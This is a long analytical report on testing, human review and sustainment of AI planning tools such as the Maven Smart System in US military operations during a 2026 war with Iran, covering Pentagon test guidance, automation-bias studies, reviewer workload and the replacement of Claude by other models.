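Chupilkin notes that companies can change their commercial models without notice, and he stored the model's identifier and the time with every answer. Testers should do the same and also record the version of each data feed, because otherwise they may not know which product they tested.

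Not every update needs a full new test. Testers can run the old and new versions on a fixed set of problems and look closely wherever the plans differ. Because an LLM's answers vary from run to run, they need to run each version several times to tell a real change from ordinary variation. This is nearly enough for a minor update such as a new map colour, but a new model also needs fresh trials with the staff. The Pentagon's goal of deploying new commercial models within 30 days of release would leave little time for those trials unless most of the other testing were automated.

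### What the Pentagon tells its testers

The Department of Defense's manual contains much of this approach. It requires test data that developers have never seen, allows that data to include erroneous inputs, and calls for examples unlike those in the training data. Testers have to evaluate people and software together, keep checking after the tool is fielded, and plan to test again when sensors, data feeds or threats change.

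But the manual explicitly excludes generative AI, which includes the LLMs that draft plans. The department says it will update the manual when test procedures for these systems mature.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers testing during development, states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because their outputs are unpredictable and small changes in the input can matter. It adds that rapid changes to a system make it harder to generalise from any one test. The guidebook leaves the problems specific to generative AI to future editions. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by the Defense Acquisition University, which trains military buyers, lists no later AI test guide up to April 2026.

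The guidebook treats AI that follows explicit human-written rules, including some optimisation methods, as ordinary software. Different guidance can therefore apply to different parts of a platform such as Maven. Standard software tests apply to a conventional optimiser and the AI manual covers the computer-vision model, but there is no detailed procedure specifically for the LLM that turns their results into a plan.

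The exclusion doesn't stop a command from using the manual's methods on an LLM. Secret scenarios and trials with real staff work just as well for a chatbot as for an image classifier. But a programme manager who is short of time can skip these tests without breaking the AI manual's rules.

### Iterative testing and learning in the field

GAO's audit *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) compared Pentagon test policy with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital models of the product and continually collecting user feedback. Policies for software and urgent purchases contained some of these practices, but policies for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending largely omitted them.

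The audit covered weapon systems in general, so it is stronger evidence about aircraft and ships than about planning software, which may follow the software route. One finding is directly relevant, though. Air Force testers told GAO that getting data and models from a contractor had in some cases taken an extra year of negotiations. An AI planning tool could go through several versions in that time.

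GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon and the services accepted seven and partly accepted five. The Navy rejected one, which would have required its test plans to describe how testers will get ongoing feedback from users. All 13 were still open in March 2026, and the planned policy changes had target dates between the end of 2026 and January 2028.

The Pentagon's AI strategy sets a much faster pace, with monthly progress demonstrations of the Department of War's priority projects and a first demonstration by users within six months. There is a good case for giving users a tool early, because they notice gaps that the requirements didn't cover, such as the missing weather data in DASH-2, and developers can fix them while changes are still easy. A staff that waits for a better tool also keeps making the mistakes it makes now.

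A lack of complaints is weaker evidence than a clean test record because users may not notice every failure. If they notice only a share *d* of the failures, then *n* uses without a report put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/(*n* × *d*). For example, 3,000 uses without a complaint suggest a rate below 0.1% if users notice every failure, but only below 1% if they notice one in ten. Peacetime users also meet few decoys and no determined enemy, so even careful reporting would miss some of the failures that matter most in war.

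A command can get many of the benefits of early fielding at less risk by running the tool alongside its staff. The staff writes the plan that forces will carry out, the tool writes another from the same data, and evaluators compare the two. The article in War on the Rocks proposes making one headquarters a testbed for smaller staffs that rely more on AI, which would be a natural place to try this. Comparing plans can't show how an enemy would have reacted to the tool's plan, so the command would still need exercises against a live opposing team.

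## Giving human reviewers enough time and knowledge to catch errors

Even a tool that passes a hard test will sometimes produce a bad plan, so armed forces rely on a person to approve what it proposes. That approval is a real check only if the reviewer can find errors and act on them. In the three-site strike, an officer reviewing the missile option would need:

- The sources. The officer has to be able to open the image of the bunker and see when a sensor took it, rather than just read "confirmed" on a map.
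- The assumptions. The plan should say that nobody has checked whether the crews are qualified on the missile.
- Time. Phoning the squadron takes longer than clicking "approve".
- The power to reject. If officers must justify every refusal to a superior but never an approval, they will probably refuse less often.
- The ability to plan without the tool. An officer who couldn't build a strike plan will struggle to see what is missing from one, and will have nothing to replace it with.

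Reviewers need some knowledge that isn't in any database. In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) explains that in British targeting doctrine a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, while a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or lead local people to stop helping an army. Summers wants allied governments to agree, before the systems are fully integrated, which of these judgements will stay with humans.

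### In the loop and on the loop

A person is "in the loop" when the system waits for approval of each output, and "on the loop" when the person supervises a system that carries on unless someone stops it. A planning tool can work either way, holding a new tanker schedule until an officer approves it or sending it to the squadrons unless someone objects within five minutes. In the second case, the schedule goes out even if the officer is distracted and hasn't checked it.

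Supervision suits work that is too fast for people to approve each action, but people are bad at supervising. The defence analyst Paul Scharre told Breaking Defense that it was unreasonable to expect someone to do nothing 99% of the time "and then leap in".

Individual approval can also turn into a formality. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines three friendly-fire incidents involving the Army's Patriot missile system in Iraq in 2003. In two of them, Patriot misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the attack on a misidentified track. The researchers blame the organisation as well as the operators. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, training relied on rote drills, and crews had learned to trust Patriot because of its success in the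 1991 Gulf War.

By contrast, the Navy had several sailors identify each track on its similar Aegis system, and its training stressed how equipment could fail. Even so, in 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft descending. The *Vincennes* case shows that a human decision can be worse than the machine's output, though two disasters can't show which policy is safer.

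*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) examines an earlier stage, when the military developed and bought the software. In another Patriot failure, the computer tracked incoming missiles less precisely the longer it ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they didn't give it priority because they doubted that operators would run the computer for so long. No reviewer at a screen could have made up for the fault. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is fielded. That is too strong for a platform like Maven, whose users can redesign workflows. But a commander in the middle of a war can't easily add links to the evidence if the software doesn't keep them, so a buyer should ask for them in the contract.

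### What experiments show about trust in machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Experiments have found both, and which one appears depends largely on who took part and what they could check.

The most alarming results come from a study of civilians, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, four marked as enemies and four as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say which it had been. A robot then gave its own opinion, which was random, though participants didn't know this. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58% of cases in a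 laboratory group of 135 people and 67% in an online group of 423. Accuracy was 72% in the laboratory and 65% online before the robot gave its opinion, and fell to 54% and 41% when it disagreed.

Participants couldn't look at the marks again and never learned whether they had been right. Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble real military procedures. For planning, it mainly shows what can happen when a reviewer can't go back to the source.

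Future officers were less likely than members of the public to follow wrong AI advice when they could check it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had also attended university and were no older than 25. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an "AI" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where all the features were clear enough to verify, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as age and skill, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

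Military training may explain the gap, but the experiment can't prove it because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar. The test also measured only whether people followed bad advice, not whether they noticed something the AI had left out.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust. For the cadets, it covers 516 trials, close to the 524 that the design would produce if every easier round with AI advice counted. It therefore seems to include trials in which a cadet's first answer already matched the advice, leaving nothing to change. For the same reason, the 8.3% figure probably understates the risk that wrong advice will mislead a cadet whose first answer was right.

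The largest military experiment found no automation bias. *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real targeting tool, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), a co-author, says in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was especially clear when many civilians might be harmed, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

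Shereshevsky warns that this is one study with clear limitations. The study is strong evidence against assuming that soldiers will automatically defer to a machine. But approving fewer strikes does not necessarily mean spotting the mistaken ones, and participants in an experiment don't face the pressure of a wartime queue of strikes to review.

An Australian experiment helps reconcile these results. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) showed participants simulated battlefield scenes and asked whether they would shoot, with and without software that labelled objects on the screen. In simple scenes, where people trusted their own eyes, the labels made no significant difference. In Holbrook's laboratory experiment, participants who gave in to the robot had started out less confident (49 out of 100)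 than those who did not (66). People seem to rely on a machine most when they are unsure, which is also when they most need a way to check it.

Knowing a little about AI may not help. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a survey experiment with 9,000 adults, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) found that people with the least AI background were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A one-day course could therefore make officers more trusting of AI. Professional experience does not always help either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites research in which inexperienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system, but also a study in which experienced pilots were more likely than novices to miss problems the automation hadn't flagged.

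### Why polished plans are hard to check

An obvious error, such as an aircraft flying twice its range, contradicts something the reviewer can see. A subtle error is often an omission, like the DASH-2 tool's failure to allow for cloud. An officer who builds the plan is likely to think about the weather while choosing the weapon, but one who only reads it sees a finished answer with supporting reasons. The article in War on the Rocks argues that better models may make subtle errors harder to catch, because more coherent writing can hide a weak assumption.

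Reliable tools also give reviewers less practice at finding faults. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If a tool produces one bad plan in 200 and an officer reviews 48 plans in an eight-hour shift, the officer will see a bad plan about once every four shifts, and it will look much like the others.

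Even people who know a product well can trust it too much. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote an email from Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who tested the company's Autopilot in 2016. He grew so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

### How many reviewers a thousand targets need

If a headquarters had to review 1,000 targets in 24 hours, the number US forces reportedly struck on the first day of the war with Iran, one would arrive every 86 seconds. The number of people who must be reviewing at any moment is:

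targets per day × minutes per review × reviewers per target ÷ 1,440

A day has 1,440 minutes. If each review takes ten minutes, 1,000 reviews take about 167 person-hours. Finishing them in one day would require seven people on duty at every hour.

| Time per review | Reviewers per target | Person-hours a day | People reviewing at every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1 | 33 | 2 |
| 2 minutes | 2 | 67 | 3 |
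| 10 minutes | 1 | 167 | 7 |
| 10 minutes | 2 | 333 | 14 |

Keeping seven reviewers on duty around the clock takes 21 people working eight-hour shifts, with no breaks and almost no spare capacity. If 200 targets arrived at once, seven reviewers spending ten minutes on each could clear 42 an hour, and the last target would wait more than four and a half hours. A commander might then ask for faster reviews, and at two minutes each the team would clear all 200 in under an hour. But two minutes may not be enough to open the imagery, check its date and compare the site with the no-strike list, let alone phone a squadron.

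Real review times are not public, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think early reports of Israeli reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. The American figure doesn't show how much reviewing took place that day, since staff may have approved many of the targets before the war. A headquarters can use the formula with its own numbers. If it expects 300 new targets a day and has two qualified reviewers on duty around the clock, each target can get at most 9.6 minutes of review.

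### Showing uncertainty, planting errors and slowing down

The tool can display how sure it is. The West Point cadets responded to such signals: they changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the public group. However, it was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A label helps only if it is accurate, so plans marked "90% likely to work" should work about nine times in ten.

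An accurate label can still make people careless. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The best policy in that experiment was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and send the uncertain ones to people. Military planners should be wary of copying this, because a vision model can be confidently wrong and a mistaken strike does far more harm than a mistaken fact-check.

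Commands could also plant known errors in the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. This would give reviewers practice and measure their catch rate, which approval records can't show. The idea is promising because there is evidence that consistently accurate tools make people complacent, but there seems to be no public trial with military planners. A small test would also give an imprecise result. If reviewers caught 16 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Exercises are the safer place to start, because during operations software would have to stop every plan with a planted error from reaching a unit.

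A second reviewer doubles the workload but may not halve the number of bad plans that get through. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of bad plans. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of bad plans will get past both. But if one bad plan in ten contains an error that nobody on the staff would notice, and their other misses are unrelated, about 11% will.

Working together can make people's judgments less independent. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes a study in which flight crews given wrong automated cues followed them more often than crews with a paper checklist, and talked less with each other before deciding. A second reviewer should therefore record a verdict before seeing the first reviewer's.

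A second AI model is not a substitute for a second person. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, teams that started with the right answer were misled by bad advice 1.7% of the time. The rate rose above 10% when several AIs agreed on a wrong answer.

The most practical remedy is probably to give dangerous decisions more review time. Suppose one reviewer spends two minutes on each of 900 of the 1,000 targets, and two reviewers each spend 30 minutes on each of the 100 riskiest. That takes 130 person-hours, less than the 167 needed to give every target ten minutes. But the command has to sort the targets well. It should sort them by signs of possible harm, such as nearby civilians, old imagery or a recent change to the no-strike list, not by the tool's own confidence.

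On the slower path, officers could also form their own view before seeing the AI's advice, as Holbrook and colleagues suggest. Participants in their study made their own judgment first but still gave in to the AI most of the time when it disagreed, so officers would also need to see the original evidence.

### Smaller staffs and lost practice

Planning software could let a headquarters manage with fewer people. The War on the Rocks article proposes cutting mostly the staff who collect data and assemble briefings, while keeping the experts who can challenge the software's results. A smaller headquarters needs less equipment and gives off fewer electronic signals, so it is harder for an enemy to find. But spare people help a headquarters keep working when its network fails or it loses a section chief.

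The proposal is sensible as long as the command works out how many reviewers it needs before it cuts posts. If it shrinks its staff because software drafts plans faster, it may no longer have seven people free to check them. In the longer term, it will also need another way to train experts if software takes over compiling fuel figures, because junior officers learn to recognize a bad figure partly by doing that work.

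Aviation shows how skills can fade. In 2009, ice on Air France Flight 447 produced inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the aircraft and didn't recover, despite a stall warning. Automation had made flying safer partly by taking over difficult moments, which left pilots with fewer chances to practise handling them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note that the cockpit's many alerts also made the situation very hard to understand, so lack of practice was not the only cause. A planning staff could keep its own skills from fading by regularly producing a complete plan by hand, under a time limit, and having evaluators score it.

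Moral judgement may need practice as well. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* describes a fear, not yet backed by measurement, that soldiers who can blame the software will take less care and that relying on it will erode their moral skills over time.

### Whether AI frees time for judgement

Keeping people involved in every step can do harm. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because the computer sets the right angle and manual correction makes a crash more likely. Kahn argues that AI could similarly take over technical detail and leave people more time for larger questions, such as whether an attack complies with the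 law. *Prediction and Judgment*, an article in *International Security*, makes the related economic argument that good data and clear human judgement become more valuable as prediction gets cheaper.

Mission planning includes plenty of routine work that could be removed. In *DAF-MIT AI Accelerator Phantom projects show human expertise remains central* (Leonard, 2026), Air Force cyber specialist Aaron Quiroga says his teams' planning takes three to four months. About 75% of the work goes into analysing requirements, writing reports and giving briefings. His prototype drafts these documents and lets users accept or reject each change. Quiroga predicts that it will give operators more time on each mission and let teams take on more missions. It may do some of both, but any saved time spent on extra missions won't give operators more time on each one.

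Targeting presents the same choice with higher stakes. In Shereshevsky's illustration, people find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system finds 50 a day, more than 180 times as many. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and limited capacity has often kept armies from attacking them all. His argument is theoretical, but it identifies a problem that an error rate wouldn't measure. A staff with 180 times as many targets has far less time to consider whether each strike is wise, even if every target is lawful.

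To show that AI improves judgement, a command would have to measure both the time spent on each decision and the quality of the result. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of legal review, shows one way to measure quality. It compared reviewers with and without an AI assistant, and counted how often the AI misled people and how often it corrected them. Assisted reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, and the corrections outweighed the harm. A command could run the same comparison on strike plans and log how long officers spent on each one. If officers catch more errors but spend less time per target as the number of targets grows, the tool is helping them check plans, and the command is using the time saved to strike more targets.

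## Keeping a fielded tool working at scale

Reviewers can catch errors in a plan only if the software is running and its data is current. A prototype may have only a dozen users, a few clean data feeds and engineers nearby to fix problems. In daily wartime use, a tool has to serve tens of thousands of people, many of them new to it, while feeds fail, AI models change and an enemy attacks the network. These demands can grow quickly, as they did for the Maven Smart System.

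### More users and far more computing

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it had roughly 80,000 a year later. CSIS extrapolated the later number from the 2025 figure, using Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months.

Palantir's figure for Maven's growth, a doubling every six months, can be checked against the user counts that Mazol, the Pentagon research official, gave in Harper. That rate would give about 50,000 users in January 2026, the same as Mazol's figure, and 127,000 in September, when he said only "over 100,000". It therefore fits the months before the war very well but may be too high after that. If the number of users grew at a constant percentage rate between those two dates, Maven had about 71,000 in May 2026.

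The computing load grew much faster. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that classified use of Maven rose 89% from one month to the next during the air campaign against Iran. Peak daily use in tokens, the short pieces of text that LLMs read and write, rose about 45-fold (4,425%), at one point reaching some 20 billion.

That would be 200,000 tokens each for 100,000 users. Few officers type that much, but an LLM must process the full text of any document it summarises, and three 100-page reports come to roughly 200,000 tokens. A buyer who estimates computing needs from the number of accounts could therefore be badly wrong.

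Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in May that his biggest fear was now whether his office could keep up, rather than the adversary. He called computing a bottleneck, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*. The Pentagon is not allowed to train models on classified data in commercial data centres, so renting more commercial capacity would not be enough. Mazol said in September that the Pentagon had asked Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a programme that would include government-owned data centres run by contractors. He also wants computing capacity in priority regions and in containers close to the troops.

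Neither official said that Maven slowed down during the campaign, and there seems to be no public figure for how much classified capacity was available when the war began. But a computer system can slow down sharply well before it is full. If requests arrive at random and wait in a single queue, a standard estimate of the average time for each one is:

*S* ÷ (1 − *u*)

Here *S* is the time a request takes on an idle system and *u* is the share of capacity in use. A ten-second request takes 20 seconds when the system is half busy, 100 seconds at 90% and almost 17 minutes at 99%. A demonstration with five users wouldn't reveal these delays. Testers should simulate the load of a war's first night, and the command should decide in advance which jobs go first, so that an officer replanning tankers doesn't wait behind a thousand routine summaries.

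### Broken feeds and fault reports

If each of the 179 data sources that fed Central Command's Maven in 2024 worked 99% of the time and failed independently of the others, all of them would be working at once only 17% of the time. Staff should therefore expect to plan with some data missing. The map needs to show which feeds have stopped and how old their last data is, because a launcher symbol that hasn't moved for six hours could mean either that the launcher is parked or that the feed has stopped.

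A user who spots an error often can't tell where it came from. If a lorry appears on the map as a launcher, the cause could be an old image, the vision model or an application that another unit built. A useful fault report therefore records the time, the data, the model version and what the user saw. The software can collect most of this automatically.

During the 18th Airborne Corps's exercises, soldiers could ask Maven's developers directly for a better algorithm. That is much harder with 100,000 users. If one in 100 reported a fault each month, the support team would receive about 33 reports a day and have to separate dangerous faults from minor requests, such as one for a clearer font. It would also have to warn every other headquarters that relied on the same feed. A buyer should ask how long serious faults take to fix, since no such figure for Maven appears to be public.

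Developers can fix some faults only by retraining the model. According to a 2024 account, they retrained Maven's computer-vision models every 90 days. On that schedule, the 38-day air campaign could have fallen between two updates, and a model that began mistaking decoys for launchers in the first week might have kept doing so until the end. The current schedule may well be faster, but it does not seem to be public.

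### Eight hours of training

The war began while the U.S. Army was still organising its training. From February 23 to 27, 2026, instructors from Army schools took a course on how to teach Maven, and the first strikes came the next day. The Army had told senior instructors to develop a standard eight-hour, hands-on course for operators. Mike Clowser, who leads the training plan at the Army's Mission Command Center of Excellence, said units were getting Maven so fast that training had to follow as quickly as possible.

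Even a one-day course is a big job at this scale. Training all of the roughly 50,000 people who joined between January and September in classes of 20 would have taken 2,500 classes, or about ten every day. Many users will have learned from colleagues instead, which works well for finding the right menu but can spread bad habits.

Eight hours of training is probably enough to learn the map and the basic tools. It leaves little time to practise with stale data, a wrong label or a broken link, so a buyer should ask how much of the day covers these problems. Such practice seems important because, in Horowitz and Kahn's survey experiment, people with a little knowledge of AI relied on it more than those with almost none. Users will also need a refresher whenever a new model makes different mistakes.

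The Army plans a separate course for people who build their own tools in Maven without writing code. Such tools can save a staff hours of work, but each one needs someone responsible for maintaining it. When the officer who built it moves to another post, the unit may be left with an application that nobody knows how to repair or test.

### Planning for the next 90 days

In the invented three-site strike, the missile option was attractive because it hit every site on the same day. Suppose forces in the region have 300 of these missiles, fire 12 a day and receive two a day. The stock will run out in 30 days. To make it last 90 days, the staff can fire only about five a day. A tool that plans one day at a time will keep choosing the missiles until they run out.

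Defense One reported that the Iran war exposed this gap in the Pentagon's own planning. US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day. At that rate, they would hit almost 31,000 targets in 90 days and almost 62,000 in 180. At the conference Harper covered, Stanley said the Pentagon was "really good" at tactical uses of data but had not linked its supply data all the way back to the factories.

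The planning tool needs the number of missiles in each depot, the delivery dates and the commander's decision on how many to keep in reserve. If any of these is missing, even a tool with a better LLM can produce a plan that works today but leaves the force short of missiles a month later.

### Replacing Claude during a war

In March 2026, Claude was the only LLM running on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*. On February 27, the day before the war began, Defense Secretary Hegseth had given the department six months to stop using it because of a dispute over limits on military use. Fortune (2026) quotes Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying its leaders had a "whoa moment" when they realised how much they might depend on one software provider.

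Officials gave mixed accounts of how hard the change would be. MeriTalk reports that Michael expected minimal disruption, but he also told an audience that connecting a model to a classified system takes far more work than putting software on a public cloud. In mid-March, Stanley said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Palantir had built some of Maven's prompts (the written instructions to the model) and workflows with Anthropic's software, so it would have to replace those as well as the model.

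On May 1, the Pentagon increased the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). The list includes Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, which are best known for cloud computing and chips, so the change did not give Maven eight new models. In a June court filing, the government counted only three models, including Grok from Elon Musk's xAI, that could support critical operations across secret and top-secret networks, Gizmodo reports.

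Stanley said under oath in the same case that Grok was already in use within Maven, according to Terra Daily's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. This is good evidence that a second model was running by June, but weaker evidence about the air campaign. *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that Maven's workflows helped US forces hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours, and reports that he credited Grok with the efficiency. However, the 38 days of strikes ended in early April, before the date Stanley had given for starting the change. Grok may have run alongside Claude before then. Stanley also had a reason to stress Grok's importance, because his statement was meant to help xAI keep the power on at a data centre.

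Hegseth's deadline passed in late August. On September 10, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, Vincent reports. The BBC's sources contradicted Michael's claim that Maven had switched months earlier. Both accounts could be true if Palantir had switched the standard functions while some units still ran their own applications on Claude, but nobody has confirmed this. On October 5, the Pentagon told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MyJoyOnline. About a week later, Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the replacement had not affected operations, Stan reports.

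As of December 2026, Claude is almost certainly no longer in Maven, and models from several other companies have taken over its work. It is not publicly known which model performs which function or how much Palantir had to rebuild.

The evidence of retesting is limited. PixelMind AI's *Inside GenAI.mil*, a summary of a Bloomberg report from May, describes 25 hand-picked "power users" comparing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI with Claude. They worked on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general portal for AI tools, so the comparison did not use Maven's data and workflows. No scores appear to be public.

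Michael also said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Users are good judges of speed, but they may not notice a wrong fuel figure in a well-written plan. Sankar's claim of "no operational impact" has a similar weakness. If nobody measured the quality of the plans before and after the change, a decline could easily have gone unnoticed.

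### Why models are not interchangeable

Palantir describes its software as model-agnostic, meaning that it can work with LLMs from different companies. A shared interface lets the platform exchange requests and answers with each model in the same way, but the quality of the answers can still differ between models.

Suppose a prompt in the three-site strike asks for a table of aircraft, weapons and refuellings, and an optimiser reads the third column. The old model always wrote "1" for each aircraft bound for the bunker. The new one writes "once, before entering enemy airspace", which is also correct and is clearer to a person, but the optimiser can't read it. If the optimiser treats the entry as zero, it will send the aircraft without a tanker, and the plan will fail.

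Models also differ in how often they invent facts. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models hallucinated on roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions. Those models are now old, and the models in Maven can look up facts in its data, so these rates don't apply directly to Maven. But the threefold gap shows how much the hallucination rate can change when a buyer replaces one leading model with another.

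A model's performance also depends on the system it runs on. An official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, where users could not build agents or connect the AI to their inboxes. This is one person's estimate about a different platform from Maven, but it shows why a model's commercial reputation is a poor guide to how it will perform on a restricted network.

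A new model can be better on average and still fail on problems the old one solved. Suppose the old model solves 190 of 200 test problems and the new one solves 192. The new model might solve all ten problems the old one missed but fail on eight that the old one solved. The staff has learned to look for the old mistakes but has never seen the new ones, so testers should examine those eight failures as well as the average. They also need to save the old model's answers before its removal, because they may have no lawful way to run it again afterwards.

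Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon has not expanded its evaluation staff or infrastructure to match its longer list of vendors. If Maven used four models and each supplier released a new version every three months, testers would face 16 changes a year, or about one every three weeks. The tests would also compete with operations for scarce classified computing. Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushing the tests could slow adoption, because operators will bypass a system they have learned not to trust.

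### Carrying on when Maven is down

Michael called it a mistake for the Pentagon to rely on one model, whoever made it. Using several models reduces the damage if a supplier leaves, falls behind or has an outage, as long as units have tested the alternatives on their own work. But this doesn't reduce the Pentagon's dependence on Palantir, which builds the platform all the models run through. Pirate Wires mentions an update that crippled AI systems at the CDC, the US public health agency, and heightened the administration's fears about who controls the technology.

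Physical attack is another risk. Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, according to the Fox News opinion article *AI war in Iran has brought conflict to Silicon Valley*. There is no public evidence that Maven ran on them, but a headquarters that depends on distant servers has to plan for losing them.

A system that works 99% of the time is down for about nine hours in 38 days. At the average pace of the Iran campaign, US forces would have struck about 130 targets in those nine hours. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that a war without AI was possible but "less desirable". Maven has replaced up to ten systems, so fighting without it may be harder for a staff that has already switched off its older software.

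A workable fallback needs computers that run without the network and hold recent copies of the target list, the no-strike list, the current orders and the positions of friendly forces. Each copy should show when it was made. Someone needs the authority to declare Maven unreliable, which is a harder decision when it is still running but showing old data. The staff also needs a procedure for when the system comes back. If planners moved the weapons store to the no-strike list by hand during the outage, Maven will still show it as a target until someone enters the change.

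## Weighing the evidence from US operations in 2026

War tests a planning tool in ways that no exercise can, because the enemy is real and nobody can stop the clock. But it produces evidence about the tool only if somebody keeps the right records. Suppose a staff uses a tool for 500 strike plans in a month. To judge how well it worked, an evaluator would need four kinds of record:

| Record | What it should contain | What is public about Maven in the Iran war |
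|---|---|---|
| Uses | How many plans the tool drafted, and how many the staff kept, changed or threw away | The number of targets struck, but not how many Maven proposed |
| Errors | Every fault that anyone found, and how hard people looked for faults | A few cases, mostly from leaks |
| Outcomes | Whether each target was what the plan said it was, and who else was hurt | No overall figure |
| Comparison | The same figures for similar plans that people made without the tool | Apparently nothing |

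The comparison between staff with and without the tool is the hardest to get, since no commander will take a useful tool away from half the staff during a war. A headquarters can instead look at the plans it made during outages, when people had to work by hand. After the war, it can also give the original files to two teams, only one with the tool, and see which makes fewer mistakes.

### What Maven did in the Iran campaign

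*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint in March says AI tools were also helping to plan bombing missions, assess damage and manage supplies, but that AI's use "remains limited" and its biggest uses are often away from the battlefield. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, says people kept the final decision on what to attack and when.

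Accounts of Claude's role differ. A source told CBS News that Claude's main task was to sift through large numbers of intelligence reports, summarise them and identify patterns. The New York Times (2026) says that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to point intelligence officers to places of interest. But Summers writes that Maven, running Claude, helped "generate and prioritize targets".

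These accounts may not conflict. Maven also contains vision models and a program that ranks weapons, so the platform can generate targets even if its language model only summarises reports. But the claim that "Maven helped" is too vague for an evaluator to use as evidence about any one of these parts.

### How much of the strike tempo was due to AI

CSIS says the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, "a tenfold increase over what was possible" before Maven. That would mean US forces could previously strike only about 100 targets a day. CSIS gives no baseline or source for the comparison. A historian could check it against the opening days of the 1991 and 2003 wars with Iraq, which also began with large air assaults. The tenfold figure may come from what the anonymous NGA official told Manson about computer vision, in which case it describes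 the speed of one part of targeting, not the number of strikes.

The first-day count of 1,000 targets may include Israeli strikes as well as American ones. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) describes a joint US-Israeli assault and includes Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, among the targets. Mint reports that Israeli jets killed him.

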